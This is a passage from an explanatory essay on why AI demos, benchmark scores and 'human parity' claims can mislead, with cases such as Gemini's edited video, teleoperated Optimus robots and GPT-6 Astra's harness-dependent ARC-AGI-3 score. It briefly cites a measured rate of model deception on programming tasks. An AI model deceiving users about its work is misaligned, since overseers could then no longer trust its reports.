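Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in a 1975 memo, *On the Function, Design, Execution, and Care of Demos*, that most films of computer performances were "faked" in a certain sense, because they combined scenes from several runs and presented them as one. He did not object to all fakery, since a program may need an artificial environment to run in, and a slow one may need speeding up. His rule was that "all fakery must be announced clearly by the demo itself". He also recommended giving visitors a fact sheet with the qualifications that presenters tend to skip when they talk.

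Google released a video on December 6, 2023, to introduce its Gemini models. In it, a person draws a duck, moves cups around and makes hand gestures while a voice comments as if Gemini were watching and talking in real time. An opening caption mentioned showing the model "a series of images". Google wrote in the description under the video that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, and it published the actual prompts in a separate blog post.

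These prompts were quite different from what viewers saw. In the video, someone silently makes three gestures and the voice recognises rock, paper, scissors. In the underlying test, Google's staff gave the model still pictures of all three gestures together and typed a question with the hint that it was a game. Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg, reported the next day that Google had confirmed using still frames and written prompts. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, replied that the prompts and outputs were real, and that the video showed what using Gemini "could look like".

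Vinyals's answer supports a claim about recognising pictures, but the video implied that Gemini could follow events as they happened, decide when to speak and answer without a hint. By Newell's rule, Google should have put the explanation in the video itself, since many people watch a clip without opening the description. Five months later, Google included such an explanation in a video of a similar assistant, Project Astra, labelling it as filmed in real time and in single takes. The ability shown in the 2023 video reached phone users in 2025, in a version of Gemini that talks about what the camera sees.

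Tesla's best-known staged video, from October 2016, shows a car driving from a house to the company's offices and parking. According to the opening caption, the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons" and the car is driving itself. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, described the car on Twitter as driving with "no human input at all". Neither the caption nor Musk's post mentioned any special preparation of the route.

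The New York Times reported in 2021 that engineers had mapped the route for a Tesla demonstration video in advance and that a car had hit a barrier during filming. In January 2023, Reuters reported more details from sworn testimony by Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's driver-assistance software, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He said that the car had used three-dimensional maps of a predetermined route, that drivers had taken over during practice runs, and that a car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. He said the video was meant to show "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could use in 2016.

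Tesla reported to California's vehicle regulator that in 2016 its test cars drove about 550 miles autonomously on the state's public roads and that drivers took over 182 times, or roughly once every three miles. These figures indicate that an uninterrupted drive was far from typical, though they don't measure the success rate on the filmed route.

Driverless cars have since become a commercial service. By spring 2025, Waymo, Google's sister company, was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week with nobody in the driver's seat. Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin that June, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. These services show that Musk's broader idea was feasible, but the 2016 caption was still inaccurate.

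Some videos have no working system behind them. Bruce Tognazzini, an interface designer who made a film called *Starfire* about the office of the future, warned on his website AskTog that actors in such films "will show no distress in using the interface, regardless of its quality". Such a film can explain an idea, but viewers cannot tell from it whether people would find the product easy to use.

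### People behind the machine

Human help can be a legitimate stage of development. Newell described systems in which people did the parts the computer could not yet do and gradually withdrew as it improved. He asked at what point one could call such a system operational. Facebook tried this approach in 2015 with an assistant called M. People were to answer the early questions until a neural network learned from them and took over, but Facebook cancelled M in 2018. This approach can mislead viewers because they cannot see how much of the work a person is doing, and some companies have concealed enough of that work to face prosecution.

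This is particularly hard to judge with humanoid robots, because a person may be controlling the robot from a distance, often with a headset and gloves that transmit hand movements. This is called *teleoperation*. In January 2024, Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus robot folding a shirt. Viewers spotted a gloved hand at the edge of the picture, moving in time with the robot's. Musk wrote in a follow-up post that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously but certainly would. The disclosure was clear, but it was not in the video, so people could share the video without it.

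That October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event near Los Angeles. Musk introduced them without explaining how much people were controlling them. Some guests found out by asking, and a voice from one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it. Bloomberg then reported that Tesla employees had operated the robots remotely for much of the interaction, although the robots walked using their own software. In December 2025, an Optimus at an event in Miami raised its hands to its head as if taking off a headset, then fell backwards. Many viewers concluded that it was copying a remote operator who had just removed a headset. This is plausible, but the gesture alone does not prove it.

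The company 1X was more open when it began taking orders for its household robot, Neo, in October 2025. It told customers that a remote worker could take over for chores the robot had not learned. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried the robot and reported that a person had controlled it through every task she saw. The robot took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Bernt Børnich, the head of 1X, replied that the company needed data from customers' homes to improve the robot, and expected it to do most household tasks by itself in 2026.

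Robots can now do some of this work without an operator. In January 2026, the company Figure released a video of its robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher over about four minutes, and said nobody had intervened. Saying so explicitly is better than silence, because the company is responsible if the statement is false. A viewer still needs to know how many runs Figure filmed and whether the robot could manage in an unfamiliar kitchen.

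If a person can fold a shirt by teleoperating a robot, then the robot's motors, joints and cameras are good enough for folding shirts, but the demonstration doesn't show that software can take the person's place. How much people help is also a question for services in daily use. Waymo, for example, discloses that its cars can request advice from remote staff in confusing situations, but that the software keeps control of the driving. A city planning for such cars would want to know how often they request it.

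### What one success can prove

Elluswamy's explanation contains the best defence of demonstrations, which is that one real success proves something is possible. That can be important news if experts believed no machine could do the task, even if many attempts failed first. Engineers also have good reasons to show early work, because investors and colleagues cannot help develop an idea they have never seen.

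The defence works only for what actually happened. Tesla's video proved that a car could drive that route with a prepared map and a driver ready to step in. Google's tests proved that Gemini could interpret certain pictures with certain prompts, but the live conversation in Google's video never took place, so the video could not prove that Gemini could hold one.

Measuring reliability requires repeated attempts, all of them counted. A single success, even on an attempt announced in advance, is compatible at the 95% level with any success rate above 5%. Ten successes in ten attempts raise that lower limit to 74%, and twenty in twenty raise it to 86%, at which a household robot would still drop about one plate in seven. The calculation also assumes that the attempts resemble the conditions of use. A robot that succeeds a thousand times in one kitchen may fail in another.

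Public access lets outsiders choose the tests. Marcus and Ernest Davis's questions for readers include whether there is a demonstration that people can "probe for themselves". When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, users could immediately try their own questions, repeat them and look for failures. A company can still attract attention with a carefully chosen example, but it can no longer hide typical answers. This works only if the public gets the system the company showed. Few people can test a humanoid robot at home, and Google did not release the largest Gemini model until two months after its video.

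Users who have access to a system can also select examples. Suppose a chatbot gives an absurd answer to a certain question once in a thousand times. If 5,000 people ask it, the chance that at least one gets an absurd answer is over 99%. A critic who shares a screenshot of that answer has proved that the failure is possible, but readers again need to know how many times the question was asked to judge how common the failure is.

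## What a benchmark score does and does not show

With a benchmark, unlike many demonstrations, readers know how many tasks the system was given. The benchmark's maker fixes the tasks in advance, and whoever runs it has to count the failures along with the successes. But decisions about how to run the test can change a score by more than the gap between rival systems.

OpenAI's launch of its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026, is a well-documented example. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes dozens of scores with footnotes. Outside testers published their own results, and a journalist compared archived copies of the announcement page.

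### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9%, compared with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

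A language model can't play a game by itself. It needs a surrounding program, or *harness*, that passes it each new screen, carries out its moves and determines how much of the earlier play it can still see. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports Astra's results with two harnesses. With the standard one, which treats every company's models alike, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and it scored 62.7%. It scored 99.9% with the other harness, which preserved its private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long sessions.

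OpenAI said in a footnote that it had run Astra with its own harness, but did not say that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the harnesses differed.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | With OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
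| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unpublished | 7.8% | No figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unpublished | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI had a good reason for preferring its own settings. Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the standard harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Retaining the reasoning and condensing long sessions, as OpenAI does in its products, raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize accepts that both measurements are useful. The standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while OpenAI's settings show what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. The like-for-like comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%, is still an eightfold gain. An earlier OpenAI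 model, GPT-5.5, scored only 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

### Other choices behind a score

A company can report a benchmark score that leaves out some of the tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. It had used 477 of the 500 tasks, because the other 23 did not run properly on its systems. Counting those 23 as failures lowers the score to 71.5%, below the 74.5% that Anthropic had announced two days earlier for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500. That is harsh, since GPT-5 would probably have solved some of them, but which model ranks first depends on how the missing tasks are counted.

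A test's tasks can also change while its name stays the same. In September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. In November its successor, Fable 5.2, got 65. The score fell because the firm had rebuilt the index with harder tasks in between, not because the newer model was worse.

A score also depends on the instructions a model is given. On FrontierCode, a programming test, OpenAI gave Astra an extra paragraph of advice, including a warning against creating unnecessary files. The company disclosed this and wrote that it had not tuned the advice to the test. Astra scored 64.5%, between 64.9% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 63.6% for Fable 5.1. With scores this close, the extra advice could easily have affected the ranking.

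Most current models can use more or less computing effort on a problem. OpenAI's scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning it ran several settings and reported the best result. In ARC Prize's table, Astra with OpenAI's settings scored 98.6% at the highest effort and 99.9% two levels lower. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a draft of the announcement sent to journalists gave 98.6%, while the published version gave the higher number. That difference is trivial, but on the standard harness Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, that model took about 44 minutes and cost about $26.54 per task to score 65, so a customer who chooses a cheaper setting should not expect the same results.

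A system may get several attempts at each task. On SRE-Bench, which involves working out what a program does without seeing its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% on one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol's attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 96% within four, so it must have kept failing many of the same tasks. The four-attempt scores are relevant to a user who can easily check which of four answers is right.

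Graders also have to decide what to do when a model refuses to answer. Anthropic built Fable 5 with safeguards that make it decline some questions about biology and cybersecurity. As *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains, Artificial Analysis let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the questions that Fable 5 refused, and the combination ranked first. Fable 5 ranked much lower where testers counted refusals as failures. The combined score is more useful to a customer who has turned on the same fallback, while the stricter score is more useful to a biologist who needs Fable 5 itself to answer.

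Finally, the announcer chooses which comparisons to emphasise. OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". A table further down the same page gives Astra 61.2 on the Intelligence Index, below Fable 5.1 (65.7) and Opus 5 (63.1). Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra only matched its predecessor on this index, though it was among the best on the firm's separate programming index and used far fewer computing steps than Sol. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unfavourable comparison, but anyone who read only the opening would have thought Astra scored highest.

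### Leaked questions

A test measures ability only if the system has not already seen the answers. Language models learn from much of the public web, where people post benchmark questions and discuss solutions. A model can therefore score well partly from memory even if nobody meant it to.

OpenAI reported in its announcement that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws were old enough for the model to have read about them, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws discovered between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39% on it. Sol's score fell further, from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% with a looser limit on the number of steps.

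Memory may not account for the whole 61-point drop. OpenAI warned that some of the newer flaws might not permit the kind of attack the test required, so a score of 100% might be impossible. The new test may also be harder. Still, the two results show that "can exploit any known flaw" would be an overstatement, and Astra's lead over Sol on the newer flaws is evidence of a real improvement.

Leaked test questions do not always matter much. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggested that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

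### Private versions on a public leaderboard

A company can choose among models as well as among settings. Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena, ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a request and picks the better of two unnamed models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many private versions on the site and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released its Llama 4 models.

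This form of selection, too, can raise a score even when none of the versions is better than the others. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. Singh and colleagues checked how much luck matters by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and several other companies' models scored in between.

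The site's operators replied that every developer was free to submit more versions. New votes on the released model will also gradually correct a lucky score. But they can't correct for a company entering a different model from the one it releases, as Meta did with Llama 4. In April 2025, Meta advertised a score of 1,417 for Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place. Meta disclosed in the fine print that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" it had adapted for conversation. When LMArena added the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd. The Next Web notes that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said the company had fudged the results.

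### Charts and changing numbers

Most people who see a launch look at the bars in the charts rather than the footnotes. During OpenAI's GPT-5 livestream on August 7, 2025, a chart of SWE-bench scores showed GPT-5 at 52.8% without extended reasoning and an older model, o3, at 69.1%, but the bar for 52.8% was taller. o3's bar was the same height as the bar for GPT-4o, which had scored 30.8%.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the faulty chart a "mega chart screwup" and pointed out that the charts in the company's blog post were correct. A second faulty chart supports the view that the errors were careless rather than deliberate, because it made GPT-5 look worse than it was. It gave the model's rate of deceptive behaviour on programming tasks as 50.0%, when the correct figure was 16.5%.

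The numbers can also change after publication. Forlini found five differences between copies of the Astra announcement that an internet archive saved on launch day. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it gave false information on an internal OpenAI test, fell from 4.2% to 2% and later went back to 4.2%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the score OpenAI listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%, and later back to 87.8%. These percentages all fit a test of 41 problems, so the first change was only four problems.

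An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and that the company had made corrections to give its best estimate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom The Next Web quotes, used a harsher word, "benchmaxxing", for repeating tests under different conditions until the number improves. Most of the revisions favoured Astra, but some did not, and OpenAI reversed several of them, so they are weak evidence of a deliberate attempt to mislead. Reuel and Hardy's stronger complaint was about the hallucination test. They found that OpenAI had not published the number of questions, so nobody outside the company could judge whether a change from 4.2% to 2% was meaningful.

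Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI proposed that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with a list of corrections at the front of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. According to the list, some charts had carried the wrong model's name, and the best result on one test came from "high" effort instead of "max".

### "State of the art"

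Researchers call a system *state of the art* when it has the best result so far. A benchmark often averages scores from many separate tasks, and a model can lead that average by, for example, three points while losing on most of the tasks. Many readers still take the term to mean that the system is better all round.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
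| Model A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 95 | 75 |
| Model B | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |

Model A wins only one task out of five, and removing that task would put Model B ahead. Oh (2026), in *Position*, tested real leaderboards for this kind of weakness. For each pair of leading models, Oh took the one with the better average and asked three questions:

- Is its average lead more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the gap between the two models across tasks?
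- Does it win on more than 60% of the tasks?
- Would someone have to remove more than 20% of the tasks to reverse the order?

Model A passes the first test, with a ratio of about 0.27, and fails the other two.

Oh's results for the ten benchmarks add up to 1,702 pairs, and at least one answer was no for 52% of them. The share varied widely by field, with 75% on one forecasting test but 39% and 44% on the two language-model benchmarks, and it was below half on four of the ten. So the headline result applies less to chatbots than to some other kinds of AI. But on one of the language benchmarks, a version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, the top two models differed by less than 0.1%. The rankings there were also most fragile among the top ten, where companies compete for first place.

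Oh counts a comparison as fragile if it fails any one of the three tests, so a model that wins on 58% of tasks fails. Oh accepts that someone who just wants the highest average may not care, and asks only that claims use more exact wording, such as "ranks first on this benchmark", and give the share of tasks won.

Even a method that consistently ranks first on benchmarks may not be the best one for a different task. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (Alvero, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared older and newer methods of text analysis on 238,892 college admissions essays. The newer methods did not do meaningfully better. The researchers use "state-of-the-art fallacy" to mean the belief that whatever computer scientists rank first will work best on every topic.

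### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A thermometer has high construct validity for temperature. It is much harder to say what a test of "reasoning" or "language understanding" should contain, or whether a high score means that a system has that ability.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, argues that the makers of benchmarks such as ImageNet, for recognising objects in pictures, and GLUE, for language, collected tasks that were available and convenient, and that other researchers then treated the scores as measures of general vision or general language understanding. The paper compares these benchmarks to a museum in the children's book that inspired its title. Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits the museum,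 which is supposed to contain everything in the world, but each room holds an arbitrary collection and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Because no finite set of tasks can represent everything, the paper recommends tests of specific, clearly described abilities.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, describes a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks aimed to measure abilities whose definition is disputed, and only about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models. A score could also mix several skills. For example, if a logic puzzle requires a complicated answer format, a model can fail because of the format even though its logic is sound.

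*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. These two scores illustrate construct validity in practice.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, on subjects from mathematics to classics. Specialists wrote them, and the organisers kept only questions that the leading models of 2024 could not answer. Each has a short answer that a grader can mark as right or wrong. The leading models all scored below 10% when the exam came out in early 2025. Fable 5.2 took the exam with tools. The exam tests whether a system can find the answer to a difficult question that somebody else has already stated clearly and solved. "Humanity's Last Exam", the paper that introduced it, says that a high score would not by itself show that a system could do independent research.

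The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects, such as designing a product, producing an animation or analysing data, which took the original freelancers about 29 hours on average. Human judges compare the system's finished files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the system's work as at least equally good. One serious flaw can get a project rejected, even if the system did nearly all of it well. In October 2025, the best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

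Fable 5.2's work fell short in nearly six out of ten projects on the second test, which makes it hard to believe that the model could replace most experts. Readers might have inferred that it could if Anthropic had printed only the first score. But the second score, 41.3%, is more than 16 times the best result of a year earlier, so it would also be a mistake to dismiss the model as good only at exams. The second test leaves out jobs that require talking to the client, working in a team or handling physical objects, so the score doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 can do 41% of all jobs.

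### Did GPT-6 Astra begin the age of AGI?

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means a system that can do roughly every mental task a person can. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for Astra with the words in its title. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a more cautious version, in which Brockman expected people to look back in a few years and decide that AGI had arrived "about this time", perhaps with this model. This version is partly a forecast, although "welcome" presents AGI as already here.

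ARC Prize called Astra's result a "step-function change", but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, a co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most real problems. ARC Prize had also warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing Astra's result.

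Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, and 99.9% with general features that any OpenAI customer can turn on. According to Live Science, independent researchers and benchmark creators warned that Astra's records relied on "heavy prompt optimization", but that objection does not fit these results very well.

OpenAI's charter provides a better way to assess the claim, because it defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Puzzle games and mathematics problems are indirect evidence of that at best, whereas the Remote Labor Index tests a small part of it directly. In the results Anthropic published in November, Astra's work was at least as good as the freelancer's in about 21% of projects. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, and a different harness might have helped Astra, but a system that outperformed people at most valuable work should do much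 better than 21% on work of this kind. By OpenAI's definition, the scores support the claim of rapid progress towards AGI but not the claim that it had arrived.

### The case for drawing broad conclusions

A benchmark score also provides information beyond the test itself, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, including tests their developers could not have prepared for. The research group Epoch AI uses this pattern to combine many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

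The index uses statistics similar to those behind school examinations. It gives every model an ability *c* and every benchmark a difficulty *d* and a slope *s*, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*))). A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a much more able one should score close to 100%. A computer finds the values that best fit the known results. The index can then compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks they were run on. If abilities on different benchmarks were unrelated, one number per model would predict the scores badly.

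According to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, ahead of Astra's 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points in two months is a large step. A rise on this scale gives good reason to expect a model to do better on a new, similar test.

The correlation holds among benchmarks, which are mostly well-defined tasks that a computer can present and grade, so it is weaker evidence about work that nobody has turned into a test. Epoch AI also found a second pattern, in which Anthropic's models tended to be stronger at long tasks with tools and weaker at mathematics and vision than their overall level would suggest. It jokingly called this "Claudiness". The choice of tests also matters, since Astra set a record on Epoch AI's index but only equalled the model it replaced on Artificial Analysis' index.

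Outside testing has also confirmed some of the largest gains companies have announced. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI then declared the test saturated, meaning too easy to show differences between the best systems. OpenAI had paid for the original benchmark and had access to many of its problems, but two other results suggest that a leak does not explain the gain. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the same set, and OpenAI used Astra's help to obtain and publish two new theorems about prime numbers, whose proofs could not have leaked from any test.

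## Claims to match or beat human experts

Companies often describe a result by comparing the system with people, because most readers have some idea of how well a doctor or translator works, but few know whether 62.7% on a set of puzzle games is a good score. The *human baseline* is the people in the comparison and the conditions they worked under.

The phrase "human level" leaves open most details about the people in the comparison and the conditions they worked under. They may be specialists or students, and comparisons can differ widely in how many people took part, how much time and reference material they had, and how much they stood to gain or lose. The task may also be a small part of their job. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index did whole projects for paying clients, but most comparisons use much narrower tasks.

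### Human parity in translation

In March 2018, Microsoft announced that its software translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Microsoft's paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), describes the test. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5.

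Hassan and colleagues defined parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations. This is weaker than showing that the translations are equally good, because a test can miss a difference if the raters are careless or cannot see the errors. They warned that the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text. Microsoft published the translations and ratings so outsiders could check the claim, and two groups did so within five months.

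*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that about half of the 2,001 Chinese sentences had been translated from English for an earlier contest, so Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler and more uniform than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate.

Toral and colleagues asked five people to rank the human translation, Microsoft's and Google's, and converted the rankings into scores similar to chess ratings. On sentences first written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. On sentences first written in English, Microsoft's scored slightly higher, 1.06 to 0.77, but the difference was not significant. They then found a similar pattern in Microsoft's own ratings, where crowd workers had scored the human translation about five points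 out of 100 higher on the originally Chinese sentences. This is the most damaging evidence against Microsoft's claim, because it uses the company's own raters and method and changes only which sentences are counted.

The choice of raters mattered too. Two professional translators saw a gap of 1.05 between the human translation and Microsoft's, while three bilingual researchers without translation training saw a gap of 0.38, which was not significant. There were only five raters, and even the two professionals often disagreed with each other.

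In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to compare human and machine translations of news articles originally written in Chinese, both as single sentences and as whole articles. One group saw the Chinese and judged accuracy, while another saw only the English and judged how well it read.

| What the translators judged | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
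|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy of whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency of single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency of whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The first row is consistent with Microsoft's finding, since the small preference for the machine was not significant. The translators preferred the human translation on accuracy only when they could read the whole article. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could call the same event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Someone who sees only the second sentence may not notice that the name is wrong. The result for whole articles rests on 200 judgements by four people, some of whom rated the same articles, so it is less certain than 200 independent judgements would be. The translators preferred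 the human translation more strongly on fluency, which Microsoft had not asked its raters about.

The two groups later combined their work in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) and bought a second professional translation from a different agency. One of the researchers checked 150 sentences for errors without knowing which translation was which. The first human translation had errors in 81 of them, the second in 103 and the machine's in 118. The second agency had edited its text heavily for readability and had dropped some of the content. Professional translators who compared its accuracy with the machine's had no significant preference, even when they judged whole articles. By Microsoft's definition, the machine had reached parity in accuracy with the second agency but not with the first.

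Microsoft found that crowd workers who saw isolated sentences rated its machine translations and professional human translations about equally. The company overstated this result when it described its translations as "at human parity" with professional work.

### Machine translation since 2018

Machines have since caught up with human translators in many of the most widely used languages. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a contest that now avoids the main weaknesses of the 2018 test. Professional translators do most of the judging, they see each passage in context, and the texts are originals. In the 2024 contest, human translations were in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs, according to *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024). The next year, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared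 Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported that human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15. The languages changed between the two contests and the organisers chose harder texts, so the two figures do not measure a trend precisely.

In the 2025 contest, the best system for English into Chinese scored 88.4 out of 100, while the human translation scored 82.1 and ranked behind ten systems. The contest did not include Chinese into English, which Microsoft's claim was about. The human translation from English into Icelandic was still well ahead, at 87.5 to 77.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro officially beat the human translation from English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, by 9.8 to 9.6. Both scores are so low that either the raters thought both translations were very bad or something went wrong with the rating, so the result is not evidence that Gemini can translate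 into Maasai.

Kocmi and colleagues caution that the contest's human translators do not revise their work as thoroughly as translators of published books do. The judges may also be too hurried to notice subtle faults. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), Popov, Negodin and colleagues had professional linguists re-examine English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 contest. The linguists spent about six minutes on each passage, compared with 34 seconds in the contest, and found seven times as many errors. The human translation moved from third place to a virtual tie for first with the best machine. The linguists' notes suggest that the machines may have become more accurate than the human but still wrote less naturally. Most of the researchers work for Yandex, whose own system ranked fifth of eight.

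Unaided human baselines are also becoming less common. For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) encouraged its translators to correct machine output instead of starting from scratch, and *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten language pairs had no human translation at all. A system that matches a corrected machine translation has matched a person working with a machine, which may be a harder standard. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic judge gave the corrected translations an average rank of 1.3 and those written from scratch 13.3. The paper acknowledges that the judge may simply favour text that closely follows the original's structure.

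In *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the linguist Serge Sharoff counts Microsoft's announcement as overclaiming, but adds that the claim looks "much more reasonable in 2025". Both judgements fit the evidence. Later progress does not correct the flaws in the 2018 test, but people who took the re-tests as proof of a lasting human advantage were wrong about many languages within seven years.

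### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for new lawyers in the United States, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, enough to pass in every state that used this version of the exam. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written work.

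A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower, so it depends on who is in the group. The bar exam is held in July and February, and many people who take it in February have already failed in July and tend to score lower. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) found that the 90th percentile reported for GPT-4 matched figures from February exams in Illinois, and he then compared the same score with other groups.

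| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Written part only |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers | About 90th | Not given |
| July test takers | Below 69th | About 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that depend on assumptions about how the scores were spread. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result but questioned the marks for the written part because the grading had not followed the official procedure.

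Which row to use depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how hard the exam was for GPT-4 might choose first-time test takers, while someone thinking of replacing a lawyer should look at people who passed. Compared with people who passed, GPT-4 was about average overall but weak in writing, which is closer to legal work than multiple-choice questions are. The multiple-choice evidence and the reported essay marks support OpenAI's claim that the model passed, and the improvement over GPT-3.5 was large by any comparison. But OpenAI's claim about the model's rank was an overstatement, because most readers would take "test takers" to mean typical candidates.

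Even a fair percentile would measure only exam performance. Clients also rely on skills the exam does not test, such as finding out what they have not mentioned. Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4, but any percentile a company reports for them also depends on the comparison group.

### AI compared with doctors

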